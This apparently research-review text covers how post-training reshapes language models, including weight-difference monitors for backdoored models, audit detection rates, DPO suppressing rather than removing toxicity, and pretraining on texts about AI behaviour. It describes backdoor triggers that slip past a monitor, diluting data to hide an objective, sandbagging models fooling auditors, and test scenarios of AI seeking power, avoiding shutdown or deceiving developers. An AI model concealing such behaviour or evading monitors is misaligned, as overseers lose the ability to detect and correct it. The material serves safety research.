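In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the SVD of the weight difference $\Delta W$ for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output and MLP down matrices. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from each. While the model runs, they measure the cosine between each token's activation and each direction, and record the highest and lowest values seen in normal use. They flag any input that produces a cosine outside this range.

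False alarms become rarer as more inputs arrive. If inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the $n$-th one sets a new high or low for a given direction is at most $2/n$, so with $t$ directions the false alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so its false alarm rate is at most 0.26% after a million inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, which comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The paper's text says the method caught 93% to 100% of the triggered completions, but its table lists 66.7% for one LoRA model. They attribute the lower figure to that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic and so had already widened the range. The monitor treats a behaviour as normal if it appears during calibration.

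They also used the directions to audit the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. After running a million transcripts through each model, they had GPT-5.1 describe the ten transcripts at each end of every direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, compared with one or two for the other models. When tested on prompts suited to emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

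These results are more encouraging about ordinary post-training than the activation averages were, perhaps because the method examines over a thousand directions and looks at extreme cases instead of averages. But a direction can produce extreme cases for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. The word "multilingual" appeared in about half or more of each model's descriptions. Repeating the analysis with random directions would show how much of this comes from the weight difference.

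Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the examples in OLMo's published training data, yet no direction's description mentioned it. Image prompts for Midjourney made up about 0.1% and had three directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. That is plausible, but the audit alone can't show whether the model didn't learn a behaviour or the method failed to find it.

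### What an auditor can conclude from finding nothing

A clean result is only as informative as the method's detection rate for the kind of change in question. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a particular kind of hidden behaviour, and $s$ the share of such cases that the method finds. If there are no false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

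If the probability starts at 10%, a method with $s=0.91$ lowers it to 1%. That value of $s$ is the rate for model organisms with undiluted, narrow training, where the auditor only needs to identify the broad subject. With $s=1/3$, the rate for the 52 planted beliefs, the probability falls only to 7%. If $s$ is close to zero, as it may be for activation averages after broad chat training, the audit barely changes the probability.

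Deliberate concealment probably lowers $s$ further. Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which auditors tried to distinguish deliberately underperforming models from harmless ones and classified only one of five correctly. Someone who wants to hide a narrow objective can also dilute the training data, which weakens the trace with little drawback in some models.

Auditors can estimate $s$ for their own case by planting a known behaviour in the same starting model, using a similar mix of data, and checking whether their method finds it. If it doesn't, finding nothing in the real model is little evidence that no such behaviour was learned. The method may also miss a behaviour that appears only after a trigger if the sample text doesn't include that trigger.

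Even a perfect method for reading weight differences would show only what changed. If the base model already had a harmful tendency and post-training did not change it, the tendency is the same in both checkpoints, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

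## Removing a behaviour and bypassing it

A model that often produced insults before post-training may rarely do so afterwards. Training may have destroyed the mechanism that produced the insults, or left it in place and changed what activates it. The outputs can look the same in both cases.

### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

Removal eliminates the mechanism that produces a behaviour, while suppression makes the behaviour rare but leaves the mechanism in the model. A bypass is a form of suppression in which the parameters that produce the behaviour barely change, but changes elsewhere in the network stop triggering them. Suppression can also work by opposition, where the old signal still arises and a new one cancels it.

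The natural standard for removal is that the model should match one that never learned the behaviour. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, uses this standard and concludes that no existing method reliably meets it.

| Test | After removal | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | behaviour absent | behaviour absent or rare |
| Finding the concept in the activations | as hard as in a model that never learned it | easier |
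| Retraining on the behaviour | as slow as in a model that never learned it | faster |
| Parameters that produced the behaviour | altered or no longer effective | nearly unchanged if it is a bypass |

Ordinary prompts can't show whether training has removed a behaviour or only bypassed it because, according to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), the last part of a network can become insensitive to information that the earlier layers still carry. Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the behaviour was only bypassed, since a model has to recognise an insult, for example, to avoid producing one.

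Some researchers try to restore the lost behaviour instead. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested twelve ways of making an image classifier forget one class. They copied the class's features from the original classifier into the altered one, amplified tenfold, and checked whether it named the class again. It did with most methods. It also did when the classifier had been retrained from its pretrained checkpoint without any pictures of birds. That classifier's accuracy on birds rose from 0% to as much as 99.6%.

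Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining had survived. They may have, but the test copied features from the original classifier, so it mainly shows that the later layers respond to those features. The tenfold amplification may also have inflated the scores. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), which studies suppression in a small network, recommends also testing inputs without the target. This would catch a restoration that makes the network report the target for every input.

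### Toxicity in GPT-2 medium

The best-studied case of a bypass in a language model is toxicity under DPO. It relies on a way of reading the MLP as a sum with one term for each hidden unit, or neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=\phi(x\cdot k_i)$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines which activations $x$ switch the neuron on, and the neuron then adds the value vector $v_i$ to the residual stream. The function $\phi$ is GELU in the GPT-2 models, a smooth curve much like SiLU. In models with SwiGLU, $m_i$ is the product of a gate and an up value, but the sum has the same form. If $e_w$ is the output vector of a token $w$, the neuron directly raises that token's score by $m_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$. A value vector that favours swear words therefore has no effect until something activates its key.

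Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such vectors in GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model with 24 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects toxicity from the last layer's activations, on about 560,000 labelled comments. It was right 94% of the time. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these made insults or obscenities more likely, and subtracting one of them from the last layer during generation made the output less toxic.

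Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences, stopping after roughly 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The weights barely changed. Every parameter group kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic value vectors stayed as they were. Cosine similarity can be high even when the change is sizeable, but Lee and colleagues also report an average norm difference below $10^{-5}$.

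Training changed how strongly the toxic neurons fired. Suppose $x\cdot k_i$ is 2 before training, which makes $m_i$ about 1.95. If training shifts $x$ so that the dot product becomes −1, $m_i$ falls to about −0.16. The neuron then contributes almost nothing, although its key and value have not changed.

Small weight changes can produce such a shift because so many of them add up. Most neurons in GPT-2 medium are nearly off at any moment, and GELU gives them small negative activations. Lee and colleagues found that the value vectors in earlier layers had moved in the direction opposite to the shift in the residual stream. Multiplying these changes by negative activations reversed their direction, so they contributed to the shift. For example, the 19 layers before one of the most toxic vectors contain 77,824 neurons. If each neuron had an activation of −0.1 and its value vector moved by 0.001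 against the shift, together they would move the residual stream by about 7.8.

The published version adds Llama 2 7B, whose toxicity fell from 0.359 to 0.138. The toxic value vectors again remained. Both the gate and the up value of the toxic neurons had fallen, but Lee and colleagues didn't find the same pattern of shifts in earlier layers. They also restored the suppressed behaviour, fully in GPT-2 medium and partly in Llama 2. This recovery is better evidence of suppression than the unchanged value vectors, since DPO typically moves all weights very little, however much it changes behaviour.

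### The correction from four models

A drop in the activation of toxic neurons after DPO doesn't show that the drop made the model less toxic. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this with activation patching in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Without changing the original model's weights, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO and measured toxicity again. If the drop in toxic neurons' activation caused the reduction in toxicity, patching those neurons should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

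| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons explain between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction, or 0.4% to 20% if we count only neurons whose value vectors clearly favour toxic words. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed 31.8% to toxic neurons, but it measured how far activations moved along the probe and didn't patch them. Toxic neurons still matter far more than average ones, since the 256 in GPT-2 medium are only about 0.26% of its neurons.

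The rest of the effect comes from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, many of which oppose one another. Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution along the probe direction $w$ before and after DPO:

$$\Delta_i=\big(m_i^{\text{before}}v_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}}v_i^{\text{after}}\big)\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron now writes less toxicity. Between 52% and 58% of neurons did so, while the rest wrote more, which partly cancelled the improvement. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons with positive $\Delta_i$ into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation starts positive or negative. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, using value vectors of length 1 that point exactly along or against the probe direction.

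| Value vector points | Activation before | Activation after | Toxicity written before | Toxicity written after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| towards toxicity | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| away from toxicity | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.50 | −0.55 |
| away from toxicity | −0.10 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The first account covered only neurons like those in the top row. In Llama 3.1 8B, each group contains about a quarter of the neurons with positive $\Delta_i$. In GPT-2 medium, where most activations are negative, the groups in the second and fourth rows contain 90%.

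Patching all four groups matched or exceeded DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and Mistral and came close in the other two models. This is not very surprising, because the groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO, which is over half of the network's MLP neurons. The test also leaves out the neurons whose contribution rose, which probably explains why patching could exceed DPO's effect.

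The percentages also aren't shares of a whole. In Mistral, patching 256 neurons lowered toxicity to 0.455, but patching the whole top-row group of about 71,000 lowered it only to 0.502. Yang and colleagues also described toxicity in GPT-2 medium with three directions, and found that many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. The four groups therefore depend on treating toxicity as a single direction.

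A further experiment is more convincing because it uses no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues adjusted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, weakening those that point towards toxicity and strengthening those that point away. In Llama 3.1 8B this gave a toxicity score of 0.241, the same as DPO, but the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well. Small shifts across many neurons are therefore enough to reduce toxicity this much without changing the weights.

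Both studies find that DPO hardly changes the weights and leaves the toxic value vectors in place. Yang and colleagues refute the claim that DPO works mainly by making a small set of toxic neurons less active. They find that neurons pointing away from toxicity become more active, which is consistent with DPO opposing toxicity as well as bypassing the toxic neurons. "Suppression" is therefore the safer word for the whole effect, which includes the bypass.

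Thousands of opposed changes can still add up to a simple result. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and found that the final activations for different prompts had shifted in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.9. They offer a derivation from the DPO loss, but the direction it gives depends on the two tokens being compared, so it doesn't predict a shared direction for all prompts. Their wider conclusion, that DPO teaches models how to behave but not what to believe, goes well beyond what their activation measurements show.

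### How far the toxicity experiments reach

Both toxicity studies applied DPO directly to base models, using at most 24,576 preference pairs about one concept. Assistants normally go through SFT first, which usually moves the weights much further than DPO does. The results therefore apply at most to the preference stage, and less clearly to preference training with many aims.

The training data also made a simple explanation more likely to fit. To create the toxic half of each pair, Lee and colleagues pushed GPT-2 medium's activations towards toxicity, using the same probe they later used to find the toxic neurons. DPO then trained the model to prefer text produced without that push, so it's unsurprising that the effect of training shows up along the probe direction. Yang and colleagues reused this method of building pairs. Training on human preferences might produce a less clear-cut result.

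The shifts in earlier layers appeared in GPT-2 medium but not in Llama 2, and the share explained by toxic neurons varied almost tenfold among these models. It seems well supported that DPO can suppress a behaviour without removing it, but no single explanation of how it does so seems well supported.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

SFT can also leave old abilities in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what each model had learned. One model learned to count how often a letter, usually a, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting a and adding one.

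Fine-tuning appears to have bypassed the model's ability to count a's without removing it. The fine-tuned model stopped counting them correctly, but when Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it could count them again and lost much of its new skill. They call this kind of small, localised addition a wrapper. If $f$ is the old ability and $g$ the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$.

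The result depended on the learning rate and on how well the old ability suited the new task. When the fine-tuning rate was a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, a probe could still read the old count from the activations. When it was a tenth, the old count became harder to read if the model had hardly ever counted b in pretraining. Tülu 3's peak rates were about a sixtieth of the pretraining peak for SFT and a six-hundredth for DPO. These low rates make wrappers more plausible in Tülu 3, although its runs process far more data.

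Jain and colleagues also tested a language model trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists and then retrained it to write them, alongside a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
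| Fine-tuned with filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The last two models began with the same share of twists, but the one that had learned about twists in pretraining recovered faster. Supporting a claim of suppression requires this comparison. The percentages are weak evidence because nearly all are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. The training loss is stronger evidence, since in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

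Wrappers are localised, while the DPO changes are spread over the whole network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL term in preference training explains the difference, but nobody has tested that here. In Mukherjee and colleagues' GRPO runs, the KL penalty barely affected how many weights changed. The wrapper and DPO studies also differ in their tasks, models and learning rates.

The later paper *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) finds something between these two pictures. It studied SFT, DPO and unlearning on artificial data, with similar tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each method slightly changed the MLP weights so that unsafe inputs moved towards the null space of a matrix, the set of inputs it maps to zero. The change acts mainly on inputs that the model represents as unsafe, so if an unsafe input produces activations like those of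 a safe one, the model processes it much as it did before safety training.

### Knowledge, truthfulness and refusal in base and chat models

Released chat models allow a broader comparison because they have gone through ordinary post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their SFT and instruct versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

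For factual knowledge, Du and colleagues gave each model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and copied in one activation at a time from a true statement about Paris. The layers and positions where this shifted the answer towards "true" were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of 0.98 or higher in Llama. These correlations somewhat overstate the match, because the lower half of the scale was set to zero before the comparison. The method also shows where information passes through the network, which may not be where the weights store it.

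Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had therefore kept the old representations usable and added others that the base model couldn't use.

The direction that separates true from false statements also survived. Du and colleagues computed it as the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of statement. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the Llama instruct model's activations about as well as the instruct model's own direction did, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. It also flipped the instruct model's answers about as well. But the prompts asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the activations came from the last token before the answer, so the direction may partly represent the word the model is about to produce. These tests also provide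 little evidence about whether a chat model tells the truth in conversation.

Refusal looked different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, and the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and instruct models. They then added each direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests and counted refusals:

| Model | Unchanged | Own direction added | SFT direction added | Base direction added |
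|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1% | 59% | not given | 59% (own) |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 1% | 100% | 100% (own) | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. In this test, it transferred poorly to the instruct model but worked well on the SFT model. In a second test, on harmful requests, it had almost no effect on either model.

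The SFT direction works in the instruct model even though different developers trained the two models separately from the same base. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction worked in its base model. Both results suggest that the base model already has some mechanism for producing refusals, and that post-training largely changes what triggers it. But similar training data could also explain why the direction transfers between the two post-trained models.

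A low cosine doesn't prove that the mechanism is new. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each model, and directions from different layers or positions needn't be similar even within one model. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may represent dangerous subjects more than refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for several kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsupported requests and of personal questions to the model. Increasing any of these directions made the model refuse more often.

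Du and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't". In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu and colleagues found about 50 MLP neurons that control the wording of a refusal but not whether the model refuses. Counting opening phrases can therefore make a change in how a model refuses look like a change in whether it refuses.

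## Pretraining tendencies that survive post-training

Comparing a base model with its chat version shows what post-training changed, but not how the chat model would behave if pretraining had been different. Finding that out takes more compute, because it requires pretraining several models on different text, giving them all the same post-training, and seeing which differences remain.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

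In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with text about AI. They suspected that a model acting as an AI assistant behaves partly like the AI systems described in its training text, many of which are villains. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion more in midtraining. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most documents about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

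The test has 4,174 questions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation, such as an AI designing its own successor, and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned because it would help the AI gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive its developers. For 2,671 questions, the synthetic documents cover similar scenarios, with thousands of documents per question. The other 1,503 have no matching documents.

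All the models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 260,000 pairs. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions. The last four rows are for additional models that were given the synthetic documents only late in training.

| Documents about AI in pretraining | Base model | Post-trained, told it is an AI assistant | Post-trained, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
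|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| bad behaviour, last billion tokens only | 74% | 48% | 43% |
| good behaviour, midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| good behaviour, last billion tokens only | 1% | 14% | 9% |

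Before post-training, a model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model pretrained without them. Most of this advantage survived post-training. When the prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained without the documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model pretrained with them did so 9% of the time. The rates were 31% and 7% on questions that had no matching documents, so the models hadn't just memorised scenarios.

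Part of the ordinary model's improvement comes from the prompt. The base models were told only that they were an AI, and with the closest equivalent prompt the post-trained model still scored 41%, so SFT and DPO had barely changed its answers. A likely reason is that Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents concern deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly concern toxic language and dangerous requests from users, a mismatch they acknowledge. The experiment shows that a tendency can survive post-training that hardly addresses it, but training aimed directly at the tendency might have weakened it much more.

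The 34% baseline is also high. OLMo 2 7B, which had none of this special pretraining, scored 8% with the same prompt. Its pretraining and post-training both differ, so the cause of the lower score is unclear, but developers can evidently reach a low score on this test without adding such documents.

### The model that read about misbehaving AI

The model trained on text describing bad behaviour throughout pretraining was the worst of the four main models before post-training. Afterwards it was better than the ordinary model, scoring 21% against the ordinary model's 34% (lower is better). This goes against a simple version of the hypothesis that an assistant inherits whatever behaviour its pretraining text describes.

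The amount of bad behaviour in the data can't explain the result, because the models that saw it only late had at most about a tenth as many documents showing it, yet ended above 40%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure gives a model a clearer representation of bad behaviour, which post-training can then suppress more easily. But the safety data barely targeted this behaviour, and some of the improvement began before post-training. The model's misalignment fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining while the share of bad documents stayed the same, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for that drop.

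Chance may also explain part of the 13-point gap. They trained each version only once, because a full run takes about 20,000 GPU hours, and their error bars measure variation between prompts, not between training runs. The gap could be real, but training with a second seed would give much better evidence than eight rewordings of the same questions.

The two-choice format also limits the other results, because a model can learn which of two written options an AI "should" pick without behaving that way in a long task with tools. Two of the paper's other tests suggest the effect was narrow. Differences in personality traits between the base models mostly disappeared after post-training. And when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI.

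Pretraining can still affect how far the effects of such narrow training spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version, then used SFT to teach them the aligned versions. When the models were later trained on the misaligned version of one task, the misalignment spread to other tasks. Having a larger share of misaligned examples in pretraining made little difference to this spread when the trained task was easy, but raised it from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the effect on the trained task when that task was hard.

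### Adding a character from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) went further in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by adding text in the intended assistant's voice to the pretraining data. A language model judged about 10% of the documents against a written constitution in short first-person reflections, each introduced by a special marker. All versions of the model then had the same SFT, in which the assistant's answers expressed the constitution's values.

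The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that the training didn't target, the models trained on reflections from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Adding the reflections only in midtraining gave no such improvement. For smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the advantage over the ordinary model was only about 2 points.

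The timing result differs from that of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit from documents added late. Their documents described decisions much like those in the test, whereas the dilemmas here required the model to apply general principles to new cases. Late training may be enough when the test resembles the documents but not when the model must generalize, although the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

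In a more direct test of pretraining's influence, Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model pretrained with reflections still cited the missing article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. Those citations must have come from pretraining, which is good evidence that pretrained content can survive SFT, though a model can cite a principle without acting on it.

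The values also depended on post-training to appear. Most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared when the SFT answers came from ordinary datasets instead of expressing the constitution's values. But changing the share of safety examples in SFT from 0% to 60% had little effect on the advantage. Neither this project nor the one by Tice and colleagues tested whether the effects survive reinforcement learning.

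### The elasticity account

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general reason why the effects of pretraining might survive post-training, which they call elasticity. It has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance is a model's tendency to keep its pretrained distribution during post-training. Rebound means that the further post-training has moved the model from that distribution, the faster the model moves back towards it under later training in the opposite direction.

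Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a token probability $p$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 takes 4. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as compressing the text better. A model of limited size has to compress all its training data together, and the larger dataset has more influence on the shared code.

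Let $\mathcal D_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $\mathcal D_3$ a still smaller set added later. Write $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for how poorly the model compresses the first two. (The paper's own formula gives these quantities the opposite sign, but this is the meaning its text assigns them.) The theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|\mathcal D_1|}{|\mathcal D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|\mathcal D_3|}{|\mathcal D_2|}$$

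where $\Theta$ means "proportional up to constant factors". As the new data grows, the fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, with 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in SFT, $k$ would be roughly 140. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs in series, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one.

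The theorem unrealistically treats the three datasets as one pool. Real training goes through them in order, and the last data has far more influence than its share of the total. For example, 4 billion tokens of SFT data would make up less than 1% of the pool, yet SFT turns a base model into an assistant. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of possible texts follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

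### Training losses in two directions

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved three checkpoints of each along the way. They collected answers from each checkpoint, then trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers (forward) and a later checkpoint on an earlier one's (backward).

The backward loss was lower than the forward loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. On the Alpaca instruction data, for example, Llama 2 7B had a loss of 0.167 going from $\theta_3$ back to $\theta_1$ and 0.235 going forward. Ji and colleagues conclude that returning towards the pretrained state is easier than moving away from it.

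A lower loss doesn't establish this. If the training answers come from a distribution $q$ and the model's own distribution is $p$, the expected loss is

$$H(q)+D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the answers, or how unpredictable they are. Only the second term measures how far the model is from its target. If the earlier checkpoint gives more predictable answers, the backward loss will be lower even when the distances are equal. Subtracting the entropy would separate the two. The experiment also never returns to the base model, since even $\theta_1$ has had a third of the fine-tuning.

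To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the safe or positive examples started with higher scores for that behavior, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The higher start could explain the faster fall, but the lower final scores are harder to explain that way. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama, although those checkpoints covered only 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The study didn't follow the effect through a full course of pretraining and alignment.

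### Later tests of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced a rapid reversal with three random seeds on newer base models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that models trained to be misaligned returned to normal after a few steps on harmless data, so good behaviour is not the only kind that can be reversed quickly.

Their explanation doesn't require any lasting pull from pretraining. An SFT step raises the probability of the training answer and lowers that of whatever the model currently prefers. In the simplest version of their theory, the second effect changes the model's safety in proportion to

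$$-\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2+\pi^-\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^-)^2$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the probability that the answer will be safe and $\pi^-$ the probability that it won't. $\tilde\pi^+$ and $\tilde\pi^-$ are the next-token distributions in each case. Suppose $\pi^+$ is 0.9 and unsafe answers begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. If every safe answer begins with the same token, the result is $-0.9+0.01=-0.89$. If safe answers also begin with any of ten equally likely tokens, the result is only $-0.08$. So a model that has learned one stock refusal should lose it more easily than a model that has learned many different refusals.

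The experiments are consistent with this. Models trained on a fixed refusal template lost their safety faster during later training than models trained on varied answers, even when that training used the harmless Alpaca dataset. But Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two effects separately in a large model, and their theory covers only short SFT runs.

They also found that reversing a model's behaviour doesn't restore the old model. Among models matched by safety score after a reversal, those with more of the original safety training relearned safe behaviour faster. The same was true of misaligned behaviour. Faster relearning is expected when training has suppressed a tendency without removing it, but Ji and colleagues' account doesn't predict it.

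*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples. It attributes most of the reversion to examples that the aligned model predicts poorly, which produce large gradients.

Tice and colleagues found no rebound when they trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The rates of misaligned choices stayed near their post-training levels. This is a weak test for most of these models, because their rates were similar before and after post-training. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI had the most room to rebound, since post-training had lowered its rate from 51% to about 21%, but it didn't rebound either. So rebound seems to depend on what the later data contains and how varied the earlier training was.

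### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. They argue that post-training then elicits and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. The three researchers work at Anthropic and credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

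Their best evidence comes from surprising generalisation. A model trained to write insecure code when nobody asked for it can express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if training shifts the model's estimate of what kind of character the Assistant is, since someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The same training examples no longer have this effect when the prompt asks for insecure code, so that writing it is just following instructions.

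How assistants talk and their activations also provide evidence that pretraining tendencies survive post-training. Claude has written "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and probably nobody trained it to do that. In GPT-4o, a feature that controls this kind of broad misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. A direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models, where it represents helpful professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias this evidence towards inherited features.

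*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that directions for character traits, taken from early pretraining checkpoints, still steer those traits in the fully post-trained model. It concludes that post-training only changes how strongly the traits are expressed, mostly by suppressing them during DPO. That conclusion is too simple, because the changes in strength can be uneven. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared how assigned personas affect base and post-trained models, and found that the effects usually kept their direction, but that a model could become more responsive to personas overall while becoming less responsive to one particular attribute.

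Marks and colleagues also report results that fit less well with the view that post-training changes only the model's idea of the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user asked for help with an ordinary probability problem or with poisoning a water supply. The model predicted the outcome leading to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 such pairs of tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome leading to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near 50%. If only its idea of the Assistant had changed, the model should have treated the coin as fair, because it was continuing the user's text.

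They consider three explanations but are unsure which is right. The Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. The model may have learned to predict situations that turn out the way the Assistant would like. Or the network itself, rather than the character, may have acquired preferences similar to the Assistant's. They also expect that much longer post-training could teach goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any pretrained character, although they didn't notice the persona model's predictions getting worse in 2025, when post-training grew a lot.

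A theory that fits this many outcomes needs tests it could fail. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes testing how much of a post-trained model's behaviour researchers can work out by questioning its base model. The pretraining experiments also test the theory, but their support for it is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues as showing that training on descriptions of malign AI makes the final assistant more malign. That holds only when the descriptions are added late, and including them throughout pretraining made the assistant less malign.

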